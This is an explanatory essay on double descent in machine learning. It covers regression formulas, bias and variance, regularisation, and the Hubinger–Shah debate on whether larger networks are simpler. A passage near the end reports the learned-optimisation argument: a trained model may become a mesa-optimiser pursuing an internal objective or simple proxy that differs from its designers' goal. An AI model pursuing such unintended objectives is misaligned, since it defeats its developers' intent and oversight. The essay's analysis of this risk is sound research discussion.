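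A single mango shows what goes wrong at the threshold. If the shopper takes one measurement, the fitted weight is the score divided by that measurement. If the measurement is 0.1 and the score contains an error of 0.5, the weight is off by 5. If the shopper instead takes a hundred measurements of the same mango, each typically about 1 in size, the smallest-norm fit spreads the correction over all hundred weights, and the same error shifts them by a total length of only about 0.05. But one mango gives information about only one of the hundred independent directions in which the weights can point. The smallest-norm fit is zero in the other ninety-nine directions, so it recovers on average one hundredth of the true weights' squared length.

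With n mangoes and p measurements the same two effects compete, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive their exact sizes. Let g = p/n. Let the squares of the true weights add up to 1 (the signal strength), and let the noise in the scores have variance 0.25. The excess test error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the score that a new mango would have without noise. It comes to

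0.25g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

(1 − 1/g) + 0.25/(g − 1) for g > 1.

The term 1 − 1/g is the part of the signal the fit misses, because n mangoes cover only n of the p directions. The other terms come from noise in the training scores.

| g | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
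| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Scores here average zero, so predicting zero for every mango gives an error of 1. The fitted model does worse than that between g = 0.8 and g = 1.33, and its error grows without limit at g = 1. Near the threshold, there is nearly always some combination of measurements that hardly varies among the training mangoes, and the fit has to divide by that tiny variation, as it divided by 0.1 above. Past the threshold, spare measurements let the fit avoid such divisions. The error falls to its lowest point on that side at g = 2, then climbs towards 1.

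This model has a second descent, but its error beyond the threshold is always higher than at g = 0.5.

The norm of the solution also peaks. Hastie and colleagues show that the squared norm is 1 + 0.25g/(1 − g) below the threshold and 1/g + 0.25/(g − 1) above it.

| g | Squared norm of the solution | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 3.41 | 2.59 |
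| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

From g = 1.1 to g = 2, the norm and the error fall together, as Belkin and colleagues' explanation predicts. From g = 2 to g = 10, the squared norm falls to about a sixth of its value, but the error rises because the fit is now losing signal as well as noise. A smaller norm therefore does not ensure a lower error, and the solution with the smallest possible norm has every weight at zero and predicts nothing.

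### What the regression model assumes

The formulas hold in the limit of many mangoes and many measurements. They require that the noise-free score is a weighted sum of the measurements, that the measurements are independent and equally variable, and that the model includes every measurement that matters. Since the signal strength stays at 1 however many measurements there are, a larger g spreads the same signal over more measurements. The rows of the tables therefore differ in task as well as model, so comparing them does not closely match enlarging a network on a fixed task.

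We can avoid that problem by fixing the number of measurements at 1,000 and changing the number of mangoes. The rows from bottom to top then correspond to 100, 500, 909, 1,111 and 2,000 mangoes. Going from 500 mangoes to 909 raises the error from 0.75 to 2.59, even though the only change is that the shopper has more data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case, the linear counterpart of what happened to the transformers.

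Hastie and colleagues connect linear models to neural networks through a regime called lazy training, in which a network has so many weights that each barely moves from its starting value. The output is then nearly linear in the changes to the weights, so the theory of linear regression applies. Outside that regime, a network learns its own features during training, whereas the shopper's measurements are given in advance. Hastie and colleagues say that learning the features could change the behaviour significantly.

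### Many weak measurements

The largest model can have the lowest error under different assumptions. Hastie and colleagues consider a case in which the outcome depends on a few hidden traits that nobody measures directly. Suppose that sweetness depends on twenty hidden traits of a mango, and that the shopper has many instruments. Each instrument measures a different mixture of the twenty traits, plus random noise as strong as the mixture itself, so no single reading is very informative. The sweetness scores contain no noise, and there are 400 training mangoes. Their formulas give the following errors for predicting the score of a new mango, where predicting zero would again have an error of 1.

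| Readings per mango | g | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 440 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.008 |

This is the form of double descent that practitioners recognise. The error reaches a minimum of about 0.18 before the threshold, grows without limit at the threshold, and then keeps falling as the shopper adds instruments. Each new reading measures the same twenty traits, so the noise in the readings averages out. The squared norm also falls, from about 0.05 at g = 2 to about 0.005 at g = 10.

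The two examples use the same learning rule on different data. With hidden traits, the signal lies in the few directions along which the readings vary most, and the smallest-norm fit keeps most of it. The fit loses most of the signal when the measurements are independent, because the signal is then spread equally across all directions. Whether a model does better by growing past the threshold than by stopping before it therefore depends on how well the preference for small norms suits the data.

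### Larger models depend less on chance

In the first regression table, the peak is entirely in the noise column, which statisticians would call *variance*. If the shopper repeated the exercise with a fresh batch of mangoes, the fitted model would make different predictions. Over many repetitions, the *bias* is the squared gap between the average prediction and the right answer, and the variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average. The average test error is the sum of the two, plus noise that no model could predict.

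Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance in deep networks. They split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves, trained one ResNet34 (a deeper relative of ResNet18) on each half, and compared the two networks' outputs on the same test images. They did this for three random splits at each width, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. Bias fell steadily as width increased, which matches the textbook account. Variance rose up to a certain width and then fell, whereas in the textbook account it keeps rising. Variance also rose and then fell with other architectures, another loss function and other sets of images.

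Bias falls as width increases, while variance rises and then falls, so their sum can take several shapes. If bias is much larger than variance, the sum simply falls, which was the most common result in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If variance dominates, the sum rises and then falls. Double descent appears when bias dominates at some widths and variance at others, and Yang and colleagues saw it when they added wrong labels to the training set. This would explain why the peak so easily appears or disappears from one experiment to the next.

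In the first regression example, bias rises beyond the threshold because the signal is spread over more measurements, whereas the bias of Yang and colleagues' networks kept falling with width. The two groups also divide the error differently. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so their variance comes only from noise in the scores, while Yang and colleagues also include variation from which images are in the training set. In both cases variance falls at large sizes, but for networks this applies to width, not to size in general. Yang and colleagues found that making networks deeper lowers the bias but raises the variance.

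Chance affects a trained network through both the training examples and the random starting weights. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) found in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* that the variance due to the training run itself shrinks as overparameterised networks get wider. Geiger and colleagues (2019) explained the second descent mainly through the starting weights. Small networks with different starting weights learn noticeably different functions, while very large ones learn nearly the same function, so the choice of starting weights contributes less to a large network's error.

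If variance causes the peak, averaging several networks' predictions should flatten it, because the random differences between them partly cancel. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels. They trained five networks at each width, each with its own random draw of wrong labels, and combined their predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold.

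Loog and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Skurichina and Duin took a linear classifier with as many measurements as examples and added random numbers as extra features. This could improve the classifier's performance. Random numbers contain no information about the labels, so the improvement must have come from moving the classifier away from the threshold and making its fit less sensitive to noise.

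On this account, a larger model does better because its predictions depend less on chance, which we can measure without asking how complicated the learned function is. The account leaves open whether the functions also get simpler, but it assumes that training has some sensible way to choose among the perfect fits, as an example with polynomials shows.

In a blog post about their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues fit polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point predicts very badly. One of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, also passes through every point but follows the cubic closely in between. A reader objected that this result depended on a choice of scale. Nakkiran and colleagues had built their curves from Legendre polynomials, a standard set of building blocks in which the terms of higher degree are smaller. A small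 term needs a large weight to make a large contribution, so a preference for small weights becomes a preference for low degrees. When the reader rescaled all the terms to the same size, the polynomial of very high degree overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the choice matters, but added that even after rescaling, a polynomial of degree 10,000 is fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes at the data points, whereas one of degree 20 is bad nearly everywhere. Using far more terms than needed to fit the points reduced the damage from noise with both scalings, but produced a good predictor only with the original one.

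### When the peak disappears

Anything that stops a model from fitting noise exactly should shrink the peak, and a penalty on large weights is the obvious candidate. In ridge regression, the shopper minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. In the regression example with independent measurements, the best λ is 0.25g, and the excess test error E is then the positive solution of

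E = g(0.25 + E) / (1 + g(0.25 + E)).

| g | Error with no penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The peak is gone, and more data now always helps if the rows are read from bottom to top as a growing number of mangoes. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that tuning the penalty has this effect in certain linear regression problems. According to Hastie and colleagues, the shopper can find the right λ without knowing the noise level by using cross-validation (holding out some mangoes and testing on them). In their example with hidden traits, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are very many readings, so a perfect fit to the training data is then also the best choice.

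However, the strength of the penalty has to suit the model. Nakkiran and colleagues kept a ResNet18 at one size, varied only the strength of its weight decay, and got another double descent curve. A fixed penalty of the wrong strength can therefore leave a network near its threshold.

Early stopping has a similar effect. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early gives nearly the same solutions as ridge regression. Practitioners often stop training a deep network once its error on held-out data no longer improves, which is usually before it has fitted the last noisy labels. Nakkiran and colleagues report that most of their peaks vanish if each network is stopped when its test error is lowest, and that they never saw more data do harm under this rule. They found one exception, ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where test error still peaked as model size increased. *Not All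 Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping is one reason why studies comparing language models or image transformers of many sizes generally find no peak, and argues that the lack of a peak makes double descent less important in practice.

The peak also depends on the amount of label noise. Setting the noise to zero in the first regression example removes the peak, since the error is then 0 up to the threshold and 1 − 1/g beyond it. But the example with hidden traits had no noise in its scores and still had a tall peak. The 400 mangoes' readings did not determine their scores exactly, and the unexplained part of the scores acts as noise in a least-squares fit. Nakkiran and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They regard wrong labels as a convenient way to make a task harder for a given network, and think the peak comes from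 a mismatch between the task and what the network can represent. That fits their table, in which clean labels gave a peak on CIFAR-100 but mostly not on the easier CIFAR-10.

### Counting parameters differently

The shape of all these curves depends on what one plots on the horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth and colleagues (2023) argue that some of them become an ordinary U if one counts parameters in a better way. Their argument covers linear regression, decision trees and boosting (which builds a predictor by adding up many small trees), but not deep networks.

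Random forests illustrate this clearly. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, and more leaves (end points) make it more flexible. Belkin and colleagues added leaves until a single tree could fit all the training data, then kept the trees at full size and averaged more and more of them. They plotted both stages on one axis of complexity, although the first stage increases the number of leaves and the second increases the number of trees. Extra leaves let a tree fit the noise more closely, while extra trees average the noise out, so it is unsurprising that the error starts to fall when the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

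For regression, Curth and colleagues count the *effective* parameters a method uses on new examples. The predicted score of a new mango is a weighted sum of the training scores. If the method averages thirty training scores, each has a weight of 1/30, and the method has one effective parameter. If it copies the score of the most similar training mango, it has thirty effective parameters. In general, the count is the number of training scores times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new mangoes.

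This count is easy to work out for the first regression example, because it is proportional to the error from noise. It comes to n·g/(1 − g) below the threshold and n/(g − 1) above it. A model with g = 2 therefore has n effective parameters, and one with g = 10 has only a ninth of n, even though it has five times as many weights. Write x for the effective count divided by n. The excess error is then

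0.25x below the threshold,

1/(1 + x) + 0.25x above it.

The second formula gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at x = 1, where g = 2. As the model gets larger, x falls, so the error follows this curve from right to left, first falling and then rising. The two formulas give separate curves, because models on either side of the threshold can have the same effective count but different errors. Together, though, they show that the number of weights is a poor measure of how freely the model fits the data.

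*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends this kind of count to neural networks by approximating training as many small linear steps. On CIFAR-10, the number of effective parameters that the networks used on training images kept rising with network size, but the number they used on test images fell once the networks passed the threshold, as in the regression example. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses another count, effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the training data pin down. It can be calculated without test data. Among models that fit their training data almost perfectly, those with a lower effective dimensionality generalised better.

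## Does double descent show that larger models are simpler?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in December 2019 that it does. He made the case in *Inductive biases stick around*, the forum post on which Maxwell left his complaint about the word "simple". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, small and large models all fit the training data perfectly. If the larger ones predict new data better, the reason must be the inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent.
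2. That bias is approximately a preference for simplicity.
3. So larger models with zero training error are simpler than smaller models with zero training error.

Hubinger had described the mechanism earlier that month in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019). At the threshold, training can reach very few perfect fits, perhaps only one, so its bias towards some fits over others hardly matters. Past the threshold there are many, and the bias can determine which one training reaches. This holds exactly in linear regression, where thirty mangoes with thirty measurements each normally allow one perfect fit, and a thirty-first measurement of each mango allows infinitely many. Hubinger explains the effect of wrong labels in the same way. At the threshold, the network has to use the one fit that matches all the wrong labels, however badly that fit predicts on other inputs, while a larger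 network can match them in the simplest way available.

Hubinger was less sure what the bias consists of, and called this the most important open question. One of his guesses, which he labelled as speculation, drew on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that happen to start out close to a good solution. On this view, a network at the threshold needs all its weights to fit the data, but a larger one could fit the data using only those subnetworks.

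He also limited the conclusion to models trained on the same data set that reach zero training error. Before that point, he wrote, larger models can certainly be more complex. Because the weights contain noise, his claim was about "essential complexity", meaning what would remain if one could somehow leave the noise out, rather than Kolmogorov complexity.

He did not define essential complexity. A natural reading is the complexity of the learned function, which ignores noise in the weights that doesn't affect the output. But noise in the labels does affect the output of a network that fits them. If the shopper mislabelled three of the thirty mangoes, there are 4,060 possible sets of three, so a perfect fit normally has to contain about 12 bits that identify the right set. Those 12 bits are the same for a small network and a large one, so the larger network can be simpler only in the rest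 of its border.

### Simpler fits in a larger class

Belkin and colleagues gave a reason to expect simpler solutions from larger networks without inferring simplicity from good generalisation. Their reason was that a larger network's simplest perfect fit to the training data is at least as simple as a smaller one's, if the larger network can compute everything the smaller one can.

In networks whose first layer stays random, the perfect fit with the smallest norm belongs to a network with infinitely many hidden units. A finite network may not contain this fit, but adding units lets it approximate the fit more closely. The norm should therefore be highest at the threshold and fall as units are added, and Belkin and colleagues found that it did on the MNIST digits. The infinite network, which they computed by another method, had a lower test error than any finite one. They also plotted the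 effect for ten data points on a line. With 40 hidden units the fitted curve had a norm of about 695, and with 4,000 units about 159. Both curves consisted of straight pieces, but the second looked much smoother.

Even if a larger network has simpler fits available, two further conditions must hold for the trained network to be simpler. The first is that the measure of simplicity must mean the same thing at every size, and the raw norm of the weights does not. If every hidden unit is duplicated and each of the two resulting units gets half the original outgoing weight, the larger network computes the same function, but the sum of the squared outgoing weights halves. Judged by the norm, the larger network would seem simpler. Belkin and colleagues corrected for this in the ten-point example by scaling the norm by the square root of the number of units.

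The other condition is that training must find the simplest fit, or at least come about equally close to it at every size. Suppose the smoothest perfect fit has a roughness of 12 for a small network and 10 for a large one. If training ends 1 above that minimum for the small network and 5 above it for the large one, their roughness is 13 and 15, so the larger network is rougher. This can happen because a larger network can produce more rough fits as well as more smooth ones.

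When only the output weights change and start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm. For networks that train all their weights, Belkin and colleagues write that the behaviour of gradient descent is "not fully understood", although they see considerable evidence of a similar bias. Their experiments with such networks used different training procedures on either side of the threshold. Networks below it started from the trained weights of a smaller network and stopped once they made no errors on the training images, while those above it started from random weights and made 6,000 passes through the data. This change could account for part of the difference in error between the two groups, although double descent was still discernible when every network started from random weights. It does not explain why error fell beyond the threshold, because all the networks there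 followed the same procedure.

The argument also concerns a particular kind of simplicity. Belkin and colleagues write that the suitable bias for their problems is smoothness, as measured by a certain norm, and that larger classes contain fits with a smaller norm that are "thus 'simpler'". When Hubinger quoted the passage in his first post, he cut the words about smoothness and the norm, leaving only "simpler", but those words mattered a good deal later in the debate.

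### Rohin Shah's reply

The post grew out of a conversation in which Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked Hubinger why he thought double descent was so important. Shah was not persuaded. Hubinger had reasoned from "double descent is real" to "larger models are simpler", but Shah replied in the comments that he started from "larger models are more complex" and concluded that "something crazy is happening with double descent".

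Which direction of argument is better depends on how sure one is of its starting point. Shah starts from the claim that larger models are more complex. This is true by parameter count, but Hubinger had already set that measure aside. Among models with random first layers, the larger ones were simpler by Belkin and colleagues' norm. Shah's claim therefore does not hold for every measure, but it is a fair default when the measure is unspecified.

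Shah thought the real disagreement might be about how common double descent is. He thought the evidence showed that it occurs in some situations, but not that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. The experiments support him on the peak, which mostly appeared only when labels were wrong or the task was hard. But Hubinger's argument requires only that larger perfect fits predict better than smaller ones, and Neyshabur and colleagues had seen that on MNIST in 2014 without reporting any peak. His argument would be weakened more if realistic models seldom reach zero training error. Shah expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", in which case a result about perfect fits would have little bearing on them.

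A commenter, samsamoa, objected that double descent appears only when researchers train far longer than necessary. The commenter claimed that everybody uses early stopping in realistic settings, and that performance then always improves with more data or bigger models. Early stopping did remove most of the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak. He thought the broader lesson was that bigger models are better both because they can fit larger data sets and because, in "a meaningful sense", they have better inductive biases. Samsamoa replied that both factors probably improve performance smoothly across all model sizes, with no sharp change from one to the other.

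That is a reasonable compromise, but the comparison no longer isolates the inductive bias. When two networks both fit every training label, they can differ only in how they behave on other inputs. If they stopped early, they may also differ in how much of the real pattern they have learned, and either difference could explain why the larger one does better.

### Inferring simplicity from good predictions

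Hubinger argues in a footnote that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalises better, then according to Occam's razor "it must be because it's simpler".

Under Occam's razor, we prefer the simpler of two equally good fits because it is more likely to predict well, but it is not certain to, so the razor does not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose the good mangoes really lie inside a circle, and by chance a straight border and a circular one both fit all thirty mangoes. The circular border will predict new mangoes better, even though it is more complicated.

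The footnote also makes the argument circular if simplicity is supposed to explain generalisation. Someone who calls the larger network simpler because it predicts better cannot then use its simplicity to explain why it predicts better. Measuring simplicity without looking at the test error, as Belkin and colleagues did with the norm, avoids this problem. Even then, a model that is simpler by this measure can predict worse. In the regression example with independent measurements, the norm kept falling as the model grew from two to ten times the threshold, but the test error rose.

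The claim that better predictions must come from the inductive bias is harder to deny, because the term covers whatever leads training to one perfect fit rather than another. But this does not imply that small and large networks share one bias, which the large network satisfies better. Changing a network's size may change the bias. Or, on the variance account, the larger network may do better because its predictions depend less on chance, which need not make any single network's function simpler.

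### Likelihood first, then the prior

Hubinger suspected that double descent would arise "even just from the simple Bayesian perspective". A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability before seeing the data, then multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed labels under that hypothesis, and rescales to get the *posterior* probability. In Hubinger's picture, the learner always selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior from a growing class. At first, new hypotheses fit the data better, which he calls "likelihood descent". Near the threshold, the learner overfits the noise. After that, the fit cannot improve, so the learner moves to hypotheses with higher prior probability, which he calls "prior descent".

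We can check this with the thirty mangoes, three of which are mislabelled. In the invented figures below, fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the rule with the lowest total has the highest posterior.

| Rule | Bits from the prior | Bits from the likelihood | Total | Error on new mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 10 | 26 | 36 | 25% |
| Gentle curve | 15 | 14 | 29 | 5% |
| Jagged border through every label | 35 | 0 | 35 | 30% |
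| Gentle curve with three tiny islands | 27 | 0 | 27 | 6% |

Suppose we add these rules to the class from top to bottom. The learner starts with the straight border and switches to the gentle curve. It keeps the gentle curve when we add the jagged border, because the jagged border has a higher total, and then switches to the curve with islands. Its error falls from 25% to 5% and then rises to 6%, so there is no peak.

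Shah pointed out that a peak would appear if the best hypothesis was missing from the class at first. Without the gentle curve, the learner would move from the straight border to the jagged one, because 35 is less than 36, and its error would rise to 30%. The error would fall only when one of the curves was added to the class. Statisticians call a class that lacks the truth *misspecified*, and Shah noted that Bayesian methods tend to do badly with them. Hubinger answered that this was exactly his model.

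Shah also described how a peak could arise even if the class always contained the truth. The memorising hypothesis would need a higher posterior than the truth, and an almost-right hypothesis that matches the noise by luck would need an even higher one. In the table, this would happen if the jagged border took 28 bits instead of 35. Shah guessed that such a case could be engineered but would not arise naturally in synthetic examples, though it might with data sets like MNIST.

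Judging by the bit counts, he seems to have been right about the synthetic examples. Memorising thirty arbitrary labels takes about 30 bits, which is more than the gentle curve's total of 29. With a hundred mangoes and the same share of mistakes, memorising takes about 100 bits, but the curve needs only about 62. Under a sensible prior, memorising therefore becomes even less probable relative to the curve as the data grow.

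Hubinger found it plausible that current machine learning gives too much weight to fitting the data and too little to the implicit prior of gradient descent. An extreme learner of this kind would compare likelihoods first and use the prior only to break ties. With the figures in the table, it would select all four rules in turn, and its error would fall from 25% to 5%, rise to 30% and fall again to 6%, which is double descent. Linear regression without a penalty behaves this way, since the norm only decides between equally good fits. Shah agreed that a prior with no influence before interpolation would explain the curve in real networks, but said that this "itself needs explaining".

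### Averaging over the posterior

A commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether double descent would still occur if one used the whole posterior. A full Bayesian averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probability, instead of selecting one. The peak might therefore come from optimisation and have nothing to do with Bayesian reasoning.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, ran an experiment that comes close to answering the question. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing 20% or all of the labels with random ones. At each width, they trained eight networks by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and ran eight chains of a variant that adds random noise at every step, so that the weights keep moving. Ideally, if run for long enough, such a chain visits each region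 of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They averaged the predicted probabilities within each chain and across chains.

The ordinary networks had a tall peak in test loss near the threshold, but the average over the chains had no pronounced peak. With entirely random labels, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10). At one width near the peak, the ordinary networks had a mean loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions about these random labels, while the average over the chains had a loss of 2.303.

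Some of the improvement may come from averaging itself. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary networks instead, the peak in classification error with 20% random labels disappeared once they combined 32 or more. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it. Cheng and Spiegel caution that their chains may not have reached the true posterior, although running them longer hardly changed the losses.

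Averaging over a posterior does not always remove the peak. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) proves that, for linear networks and data with noisy labels, the error of the average prediction still grows without limit as the number of examples approaches the number of input measurements. The posterior in that theorem contains only networks that fit the data perfectly, so every noisy label is treated as exact. When examples outnumber measurements, the error formula is the same as for ordinary least squares.

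In the regression example with independent measurements, a Bayesian learner who knows the noise level, allows for it, and has a bell-shaped prior of the right width arrives at exactly the ridge penalty that removes the peak. So the peak seems to come from fitting noisy labels perfectly, whether the learner averages over solutions or optimises for one. This supports Hubinger's suspicion that current training underweights the prior, but not his suggestion that a simple Bayesian learner would naturally show double descent.

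In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) discuss an apparent conflict between double descent and the Bayesian form of Occam's razor. A Bayesian compares models by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model gives the data, averaged over its prior for the parameters. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and so gives less to each. Polson and Sokolov's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. An arithmetic progression has a starting value and a step. If each can be any whole number from −50 to 50, there are 10,201 progressions, and only one gives the sequence. A cubic curve can also pass through the four points, but if its four coefficients have the same range, there are about 104 million cubics, and again only one fits. The data therefore favour the progression by a factor of about 10,000.

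Polson and Sokolov argue that a very large model can still predict well because its prior constrains the parameters. They define Bayesian double descent as a second fall in expected error once parameters outnumber observations, and they attribute this fall to the prior on the parameters within each model. To illustrate, they fit polynomials of up to degree 50 to twenty noisy points from a sine wave. The error is lowest around degree 5, peaks near degree 20 and then falls.

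The curves in that illustration are smallest-norm fits, not averages over a posterior, so they do not show that a full Bayesian analysis would produce a peak. The illustration also uses Legendre polynomials, which favour low degrees when the weights are small, as the reader of Nakkiran and colleagues' blog post had observed. But the dependence on the choice of polynomials supports Polson and Sokolov's main point, that the second descent relies on a suitable prior. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn't* notes that Polson and Sokolov work with simpler mathematical models than the deep networks in which researchers mostly see double descent.

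Hubinger's conclusion follows less directly on their account. The smaller model can still be simpler and more probable, as measured by marginal likelihood, even when the larger model predicts well. The larger model is simple in the sense that its prior favours simple functions.

### The link to learned optimisers

Hubinger thought it was a myth that simplicity will stop mattering as models become more powerful. In Bayesian statistics, enough data will outweigh any prior that isn't zero, and he had heard people conclude from this that inductive biases would become negligible as data sets and models grew. He replied that all the gains past the threshold come from the implicit prior.

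Shah thought that inductive bias matters less when only the data set grows and more when only the model grows. Singling out one function takes more information in a larger model, and if the data set hasn't grown, the extra information has to come from the bias. Whether inductive bias will matter more in the future therefore depends on whether models or data sets grow faster.

Hubinger cared about the answer because he had been giving talks on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about the possibility that training produces a *mesa-optimiser*, a model that itself searches for outputs that score well by some internal objective. A route planner could store the best route between every pair of towns, or store a map and search it. The search program is much shorter than the list of routes. Hubinger held that learned optimisers are "simple, compressed policies" in this sense, so a lasting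 bias towards simplicity would favour them. The danger is that the internal objective may differ from the one the designers trained for. He added in his first post that the same bias would favour simple proxies for the intended objective.

The argument requires training to favour short programs, and Maxwell objected that a bias towards smoothness is not enough. Even if smooth functions tend to be compressible, he wrote, learned optimisers and the functions that training finds may be different subsets of the compressible functions. The route planner shows that a program that searches can be short but far from smooth, because a small change in the length of one road can switch the best route to a completely different one. Belkin and colleagues' norm gives no reason to expect larger networks to move towards such programs.

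Maxwell also suggested that an agent might come from the act of compressing rather than from being compressible. Even if a general method could in principle replace a smooth function, the function won't necessarily apply that method in unfamiliar situations. He expected a preference for short descriptions to matter in the long run because it is so useful, but he doubted that stochastic gradient descent has one.

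Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* questioned whether search programs are short when implemented in a neural network. A plain multilayer perceptron needs separate weights for each round of a search loop. Training would also have to discover each round separately, because it adjusts the weights in each part of the network without copying what works elsewhere. Transformers apply the same weights to every word or word fragment in the text, but in parallel, so one application cannot build on the result of another. Recurrent networks are the clear exception because they feed their output back into the same weights.

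This objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because feeding each word it produces back in as input for the next creates a loop. The objection still applies fully to what the model can compute before producing its first word. It also means that "compressed" has to refer to the network's own language, in which the shortest way to do something may not be the shortest program.

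Shah thought the case for learned optimisers should not rest on double descent. He thought human brains are underparameterised too, so results about models that fit their training data perfectly don't apply to them, but he still considered humans mesa-optimisers.

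## Do larger networks learn smoother functions?

Several groups have measured how smooth the learned function is at different network sizes, without using test error to judge simplicity. In most of their experiments, the function gets rougher as the network grows, until the network is just large enough to fit its training data, and then gets smoother. In one experiment, heavy label noise reversed the trend.

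Linear regression follows the same pattern. The steepest slope of its prediction equals the norm of its weights. In the earlier example with independent measurements, this norm peaked at the threshold and then fell. Beyond about twice the threshold size, the prediction became much flatter than the true relationship, and its error rose.

### Slopes at the training images

A deep network's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope at any input, and computing it exactly is computationally intractable. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, therefore measured slopes only at the training images. A network of rectified linear units is linear in a small region around almost any image, so its slope there is easy to calculate. For each image, they took the slope in the direction that changes the output most, then calculated the root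 mean square of these slopes over the training set. This average cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant.

They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. The narrowest networks had one filter in their first stage and the widest had 64, with two, four and eight times as many in the later stages. To isolate the effect of size, they used a fixed learning rate and no explicit regularisation. The average slope rose until the networks were just wide enough to fit every training label, then fell. This happened with every architecture, data set and noise level they tried, and the test error followed a similar pattern. They found the same pattern in vision transformers and reported similar results for translation.

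Slopes may differ away from the training images, so Gamba and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the slope at any input. They multiplied together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This limit also peaked near the threshold, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies softness by 10 and colour by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave both unchanged, so the true slope is 1, but the product of the two largest factors is 100. The Lipschitz constant lies between the average slope and this limit. It probably peaks too, but the two measurements do not prove it.

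Both measures also depend on the scale of the output. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles every slope without changing the predicted classes, so a network could appear smoother merely because its scores are smaller.

Gamba and colleagues link these slopes to the weights. Take a single rectified unit with input x = 0.5, incoming weight w = 2 and outgoing weight a = 3, so that the output is a·w·x. A small change in x changes the output by a·w = 6 times as much, and a small change in w changes it by a·x = 1.5 times as much. The slope in x is always w/x times the slope in w, here four times. For whole networks, the group proved that

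average squared slope in the inputs ≤ (W/r)² × average squared slope in the weights,

where W measures the size of the first layer's weights and r is the length of the shortest training input, treated as a list of numbers. If the output responds only weakly to changes in the weights, it therefore cannot respond strongly to changes in the training images, unless W is large or r is small. The group also found that the curvature of the training loss, as the weights vary, peaks near the threshold and then falls. Larger networks thus end training in flatter regions of weight space, and a related bound connects that flatness to smoothness in the inputs.

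### The neighbourhood of a wrong label

A large network could fit a wrong label with a narrow spike and leave the rest of the function almost unchanged. The polynomial of degree 10,000 in Nakkiran and colleagues' blog post did roughly this. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) checked whether deep networks do the same.

They measured how steeply the loss changes around each training image, treating correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. They altered each image in realistic ways, such as changing its colours, because most random changes to pixels produce pictures unlike any real photograph. They increased the strength of the change step by step so that they could measure steepness over a neighbourhood of similar pictures.

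The steepness rose and then fell as the networks grew, and also as training lengthened, with higher peaks around wrong labels. Small networks that could only just fit the data used sharp changes to fit both correct and wrong labels. Large networks confidently gave the wrong label to a large neighbourhood around each mislabelled image. In the mango example, the island around a mislabelled mango would get broader as the network grows.

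This is evidence against the idea that large networks predict well by confining errors to tiny regions around mislabelled training images. A function that gives the wrong label across a broad region can be smoother than one that does so only in a narrow region, but it mislabels any new mango image that falls in the broad region. Large networks could still predict well if few new images resemble a recoloured copy of a mislabelled training image, but the measurements around training images do not show whether this is the case. Gamba and colleagues also report practical cases in which a smoother learned function did not predict better.

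### How many inputs interact

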